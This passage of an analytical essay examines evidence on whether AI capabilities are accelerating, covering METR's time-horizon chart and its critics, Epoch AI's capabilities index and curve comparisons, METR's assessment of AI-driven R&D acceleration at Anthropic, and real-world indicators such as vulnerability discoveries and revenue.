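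A failure that recurs every time can't contradict the chart either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour programming job that GPT-5 gets wrong ten times in a row would be like the tasks it always failed.

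To challenge the chart with failures, a critic would need to choose a set of tasks in advance. The critic would then have to show either that models fail these tasks more often than the curve predicts for tasks of that length, or that newer models fail them as often as older ones do.

Failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

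This happens because the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for each result is minus the logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure adds 6.9 to the total penalty if the curve predicted 99.9% success, but only 0.7 if it predicted 50%, so the first counts about ten times as much. To reduce the penalty, the fit makes the curve shallower. That lowers the predicted success on short tasks and raises it on very long ones, where few results counteract the increase.

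Careless mistakes can therefore increase a model's headline figure, though the effect was substantial only for Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of the task set. Critics are still right that the 50% figure hides silly mistakes, and the 80% figure is more useful for that concern. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

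### The doubling times

The March 2025 paper found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had earlier seen a reasonable case for much faster progress, such as a horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

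In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and updated its estimates for 14 models. The table gives the doubling time for different starting dates.

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the revision lowered the estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, so the line between them is steeper. The measured pace since 2023 rose by about a quarter, although both columns use mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Its 95% interval for the revised figure is 107 to 161 days.

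A few months later, the revised task set was also too limited to measure the newest models reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) counts eight doublings in task length from GPT-4 to that point, or about one every four and a half months.

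METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached task lengths of up to 27 hours.

The best horizon grew from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later. That takes log₂ 27, or about 4.8 doublings, which is roughly one every 4.2 months. At a steady doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours.

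The two rates can differ because a fitted line uses every model in its period, while the rough check uses only the two endpoints. The endpoints are also imprecise. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of March 2025, runs from 32 to 106 minutes. The same calculation gives a doubling every 3.5 months if it starts from 32 minutes and every 5.1 months if it starts from 106. The 27-hour figure also comes from a different set of tasks.

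Much of the difference between the original seven-month doubling time and the 3.6-month one comes from the period each covers, since the seven-month figure includes the slower years from 2019. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that the pace simply doubled, as people sometimes assume. At about 110 days, 3.6 months is also longer than the 89-day doubling time METR had already measured in January for models released since 2024.

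Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty was close to that line for most task lengths but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

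The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the growth in those years may have been easier to achieve. That stretch can't explain the growth since then. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

### Where the tasks run out

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is much further from the estimate because, when a model passes nearly every task, there is little evidence of how long tasks must be before it starts to fail. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that METR's David Rein warned that such measurements were extremely noisy. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Mythos Preview had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

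METR is also least certain about the lengths of the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, people had completed only five under timed conditions. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Tasks whose lengths were overestimated are overrepresented among the longest, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might reduce those horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

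A few tasks can also change the result. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from the AI research problems, which Opus 4.6 had done very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

These uncertainties make little difference to a trend that covers several doublings. Cutting the newest estimate by 30% removes about half a doubling, which is about two months of growth at the trend's rate. The uncertainties matter a lot when comparing two models released a few months apart.

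Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how easy it is to overreact to one estimate. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative, but that the specific number should not be taken literally. The 27 hours in METR's November report is close to the original forecast, though the tasks are different.

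### Witkin's case against the baseline

Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) accepted that some of the chart made sense but argued that an intriguing graph need not mean very much. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published later in the newsletter Transformer, is the most detailed criticism. Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace human workers, and he mainly criticizes its figures for how long the tasks take humans.

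METR recruited people for its main group of tasks mostly through its employees' professional network. The original chart used 286 successful attempts on 97 of these tasks, about three each. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, so slower people earned more. It also paid bonuses, but the one for speed went only to the fastest person on each task. Witkin thinks the average participant still earned more by going slowly, though he doesn't estimate how much this lengthened the times.

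Witkin's best evidence comes from METR's paper. Staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25–75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's code, its engineers were also 5 to 18 times faster than its paid participants. Witkin argues that if a specialist needs one hour for a task that takes a participant five, calling it a five-hour task overstates what the model can replace.

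METR largely agrees about the facts. It says on its page that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and it advises readers to think of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. That is a reasonable comparison for a model, which doesn't know the project either. But an employer deciding whether to use AI may have an experienced person available, in which case that person's shorter time is the relevant one.

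Defenders reply that a constant error would not affect the trend. If every human time is ten times too long, the 27 hours becomes 2.7, but the doubling time stays the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, task length grows tenfold in about a year, enough to offset the error.

Witkin answers that the error is probably not constant, because specialists may save little time on short tasks and much more on long ones. If they are twice as fast on one-hour tasks and ten times as fast on 27-hour tasks, the growth from 1 hour to 27 becomes growth from half an hour to 2.7 hours. That is 2.4 doublings in 20 months, or one every 8 months. Correcting for an error that grows with task length could therefore halve the measured pace, so the objection deserves a test.

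*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Witkin had complained that METR's intervals left this uncertainty out. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

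Two of the details count against Witkin's argument. METR leaves out people who failed a task, and counting them raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether stronger participants had received the harder tasks. If they had, METR's times for long tasks would be too short relative to the rest, and the true growth would be faster. Neither detail settles whether specialists would cut the times for long tasks more than for short ones. Answering that would require timing specialists on the tasks.

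Witkin also worries that models may have seen the answers. He could match 35 of the original task families to METR's records of leaks, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. METR's comparison with the private tasks, published in March 2026, largely resolves this concern for the models it covers, because most of them did about as well without the public tasks. The comparison does not rule out other kinds of leaks.

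A reader who agreed with some of the critique objected to its conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved". The reader suggested that Witkin predict in writing how long a differently paid group would take, and ask METR or another research group to test the prediction.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

The chart covers mostly software tasks, and METR does not claim that its figures apply elsewhere. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The statement that AI can do "27-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete without the kind of task.

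Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR's original paper lists the differences: a program scores the result, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the work, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 such factors. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half, and thinks this should have been the headline result. It would have given readers a better idea of what models could then do at work, but it is a poor guide to today's models because those tested date from March 2025 or earlier, when the best horizon was about an hour.

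Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, has also said that there are "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph", in a remark quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson. A common mistake is to read the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours may take a model well under an hour. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up and work in parallel. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

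The November update includes tasks that need more judgement, and models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks also rose, from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to company data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

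### The cost of a success

The chart doesn't show what a successful run costs. If developers got longer horizons mainly by spending more on each attempt, the trend would slow once attempts became too expensive. Redwood Research found that successful runs stay cheap compared with human work, even on longer tasks, which is good evidence against this concern for tasks of this kind.

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for open-ended improvement work called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

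METR used interviews with contributors and an AI's estimates to calculate that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. Six models then started from a recent record, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

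At METR's rate, $10,000 spent on people would buy an improvement of about 4%, so anyone with that much to spend should still have hired people. The human rate is very uncertain, and contestants had already found the easier improvements. The trial also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

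## Testing whether progress has accelerated

METR's chart covers mostly software tasks, so the faster growth since 2023 may not hold for other abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many more tests. Even with good data, acceleration is harder to establish than progress, because calculating a rate of improvement takes only two dates, while detecting a change in that rate takes at least three. A point on the scale also has to represent the same amount of improvement at every date.

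### One scale from many benchmarks

Few benchmarks can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because the old tests are saturated and the new ones are too hard for the older model. Epoch AI deals with this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay critical of all such scales, gives the formula as

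expected score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

Suppose α is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. Model P has taken only the easy one and scored 73%, while model Q has taken only the hard one and scored 27%. A third model has taken both and scored 95% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. The third model is 3 units above the easy benchmark and level with the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 3 units above the easy one. P is 1 unit above the easy benchmark. Q is 1 unit below the hard one, which puts it 2 units above the easy one. Q is therefore 1 unit more capable than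 P, despite its much lower score.

The real index combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models by Lewis's count, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, whereas GPT-5 scored 2.7 in an early version. Epoch AI treats equal differences in score as equal amounts of progress, but a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

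### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI analyzed models released up to the end of 2025 and found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. It dated the change to April 2024, when the pace rose by 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend in the index. The release could still account for the bend. If scores jump and the two fitted lines have to meet, the second line must start climbing before the jump to reach the new level.

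The slow early pace is less certain than the later pace. Google's GLaM had the best score in December 2021, but its interval runs from 89 to 116 points, almost as wide as the gain from GPT-4 to the end of 2025. The best score also rose by less than 2 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release, so a comparison that starts during that lull will show a larger acceleration than one that starts earlier.

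### Eight curves and four measures

A bend can also result from the choice of curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

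| Curve | Formula, with t in years | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Separate lines | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | constant within each group |
| Broken line | a line with at most one bend | changes once at most |
| Logarithmic addition | a + t(b + c ln t) | keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
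| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | keeps rising, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A curve with more parameters can nearly always fit past scores better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors in the curve's predictions for later models. Then it added one more observation and repeated the procedure. Its main criterion, chosen beforehand, was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff.

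Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, and its main conclusions held in all four. One version kept only models that set a record, and another kept only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two assigned a value to every day, and one of these filled the gaps between records with straight lines, so that a busy month of releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI then checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the days, changed which curve ranked first.

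On three of the measures, a single straight line predicted clearly worse than curves that allow acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But several curves with a continually rising rate did nearly as well on individual measures, so the comparison isn't enough to determine the exact growth rate or whether the acceleration is over.

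Progress that sped up once and then held steady can look the same for years as progress that keeps accelerating, but the two lead to very different forecasts. For example, one line might rise 14 points a year, while a curve starts at a pace of 12 points a year and that pace increases by 2 each year. For the first two years they stay within one point of each other, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in most models' scores. After four years the curve is 8 points higher.

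Later public scores fit a steady pace better than an accelerating one, at least up to June 2026. Epoch AI describes the best reasoning models as improving linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The record score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 14.9.

WeirdML V2 was the only measure that showed no sign of acceleration, and a straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs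 can check the answers, so they are good evidence of faster progress on tasks that can be checked this way but much weaker evidence about other work.

Even on checkable tasks, the faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, puts the growth in task length at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company can easily increase its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold while that spending is a small part of the budget, but once it reaches half, it can grow little faster than the budget itself. METR's November update still showed about tenfold growth.

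### METR's study of Anthropic

Public scores omit the models that companies use internally, which are the ones that would speed up the companies' own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews.

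The main figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

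The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Internal tests are less likely to leak onto the web, but the company that trains the models also writes the tests. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits one line to the models before a chosen point and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

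The choice of that point can change the ratio a great deal. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the ratio was 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second line was then fitted to very few models. By October there were more models after the break, so METR's estimate is considerably more stable than those early ones.

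#### One jump or a faster pace?

The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a factor of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

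A rival interpretation is that the public models show one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise improve at the same rate as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz calls this a valid reading of the public data, though he was always sceptical of it, and he thinks the unreleased models rule it out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

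Anthropic's figures show how a single jump can look like faster progress. Its leading models up to Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year on the internal index, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend. Over six months, steady growth would add 6.8 points and the jump another 5.8, so progress would seem 1.85 times as fast as before. Over a full year, the same jump would produce a factor of only 1.43. A single jump of that size therefore can't easily explain a factor of 1.9 over the year to October 2026, although the estimate's lower limit of 1.5 is close to 1.43.

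Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends 12 days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the ratio falls to 1.3. Most of the public evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated therefore comes from one model, Claude Fable 5.

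Anthropic was also catching up. In September 2025 its best public model was 3 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. The record across all companies rose at an unchanged pace throughout, so Anthropic's faster progress had not yet sped up the frontier. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make its later pace look more exceptional than it is.

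#### How much of it came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast as before, this implies it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI assistance. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI still mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

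Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

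The amount of code merged is less subjective evidence. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes*, a collection of rough research updates, that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That estimate also concerns individuals, so it can't confirm that the company's overall progress doubled.

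#### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

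Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress could attract investors.

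According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration. This supports the finding, because the team probably did not go looking for it. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### Scales without equal units

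Lewis's objection applies to Anthropic's index as well as Epoch AI's. To say that progress has accelerated, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that no scale of AI capability has this property.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, answer 50%, 73% and 88% of the questions on a benchmark.

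| Way of measuring | First year's gain | Second year's gain | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 23 | 15 | slowing |
| Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1 | 1 | steady |
| Share of the remaining errors removed | 46% | 56% | accelerating |

All three rows describe the same results. The log-odds of a success rate p are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and for these models they are 0, 1 and 2. The models improve evenly on the ECI because its formula uses σ, which converts equal steps in log-odds into equal steps in capability. The data do not require this choice, since a simpler formula, in which the expected score rises in a straight line between 0% and 100%, fits the benchmark results about equally well.

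Time horizons are no better if we count them in minutes. METR estimated 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, so by that count a single upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all earlier AI progress combined. If we count doublings, the upgrade was worth about 1.3, which seems far more sensible. But that is the reason for preferring doublings, and METR's measurements can't show that each doubling is an equal step in ability.

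Lewis concedes that the choice of formula barely changes the shape of the ECI. He worries more that the benchmarks changed along with the models. In 2024 researchers introduced many new tests, mostly of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. If the new tests skewed the ECI toward the new models' strengths, steady progress could look like a sudden acceleration.

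METR's chart may have a similar problem, because its shortest tasks are single steps and its longer ones combine many. Errors compound over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so the same improvement has a much larger effect on longer tasks. Lewis finds that growth in METR's scores speeds up at about the point where models finish the short tasks. If so, the ECI and METR's chart might share a distortion instead of confirming each other. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration, as expected if this explanation is right.

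Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if reasoning models really had improved faster and the formula had measured them correctly. A useful test would be to run old and new models on many tasks, chosen without regard to what either does well, and see whether the bend remains.

The problem of units affects the evidence against a plateau much less. Stretching or squeezing a scale can make steady growth look faster or slower, but it can't change the order of the models. If new models keep beating old ones by clear margins on tests where scores can still rise, progress has not stopped on any version of the scale. The plateau claims of 2025 are therefore easier to reject than the claim of steady progress since 2024.

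### Results outside the benchmarks

Lewis recommends looking at specific consequences, such as security incidents or what people will pay. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) did something similar in August, using public records of new discoveries. The discovery of software vulnerabilities accelerated sharply. Maintainers of the security library OpenSSL disclosed 39 in a little over seven months of 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025, and AI had found at least 18 of the 39. The number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited grew much more slowly, which could mean that many new finds are minor or that exploitation takes longer to show up.

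METR thought that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but found this hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a large preprint server nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no increase in figures, tables or theorems per paper, and no fall in errors in theorems since 2022.

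METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of improving algorithms, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the exponent for multiplying large matrices. Soon afterward, in October, OpenAI lowered that exponent by about 0.12, some 50 times the combined 0.0024 from six earlier improvements since 2010. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 26 years before AI solved two more between September and November. A few famous results can't provide a precise rate, but the case for acceleration in mathematics is much stronger in December than it was in August.

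Revenue is an attractive measure of progress because its units are equal. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so part of the rise in the growth rate reflects Anthropic's larger share of the total. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 10% and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second, and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

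Output is harder to measure when people have to decide whether to accept it. METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Useful output will grow faster than the benchmark scores if that share falls over time, and more slowly if it rises. A single measurement can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

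Repeating the measurements in the table below on at least three dates would distinguish acceleration from steady progress or a plateau better than scores at a model's launch. "Gains" means improvements on a scale fixed in advance, such as log-odds.

| Measurement | Favours acceleration | Favours steady progress | Favours a plateau | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tests built before the models | Models master each equally hard new test sooner than the last | Each test takes about as long as the last | Scores stay well below the maximum over several releases | Models mastered each ARC-AGI version sooner than the one before, partly through practice on the format |
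| Fixed cost per task | Yearly gains grow at the same cost | Yearly gains stay equal at the same cost | Scores rise only when spending rises | No long series at a fixed price; WeirdML V2, which limits attempts, shows steady progress |
| Private tasks the developer has never seen | Gains speed up as they do on public tests | Gains stay equal | Public scores rise while private ones stop | Most models' time horizons change little without METR's public tasks; Anthropic's internal tests are private only from outsiders |
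| Effort needed to find a failure | The number of fresh questions per failure multiplies by a larger factor each year | It multiplies by the same factor each year | It stays the same | No series yet; Google's exam of elementary questions could start one |
| Results in real work | Accepted work or discoveries grow at a rising rate | They grow at a constant rate | They level off while demand remains | Sharp acceleration in finding vulnerabilities and strong signs of it in mathematics; freelance scores rose faster in 2026, but the harness also changed |
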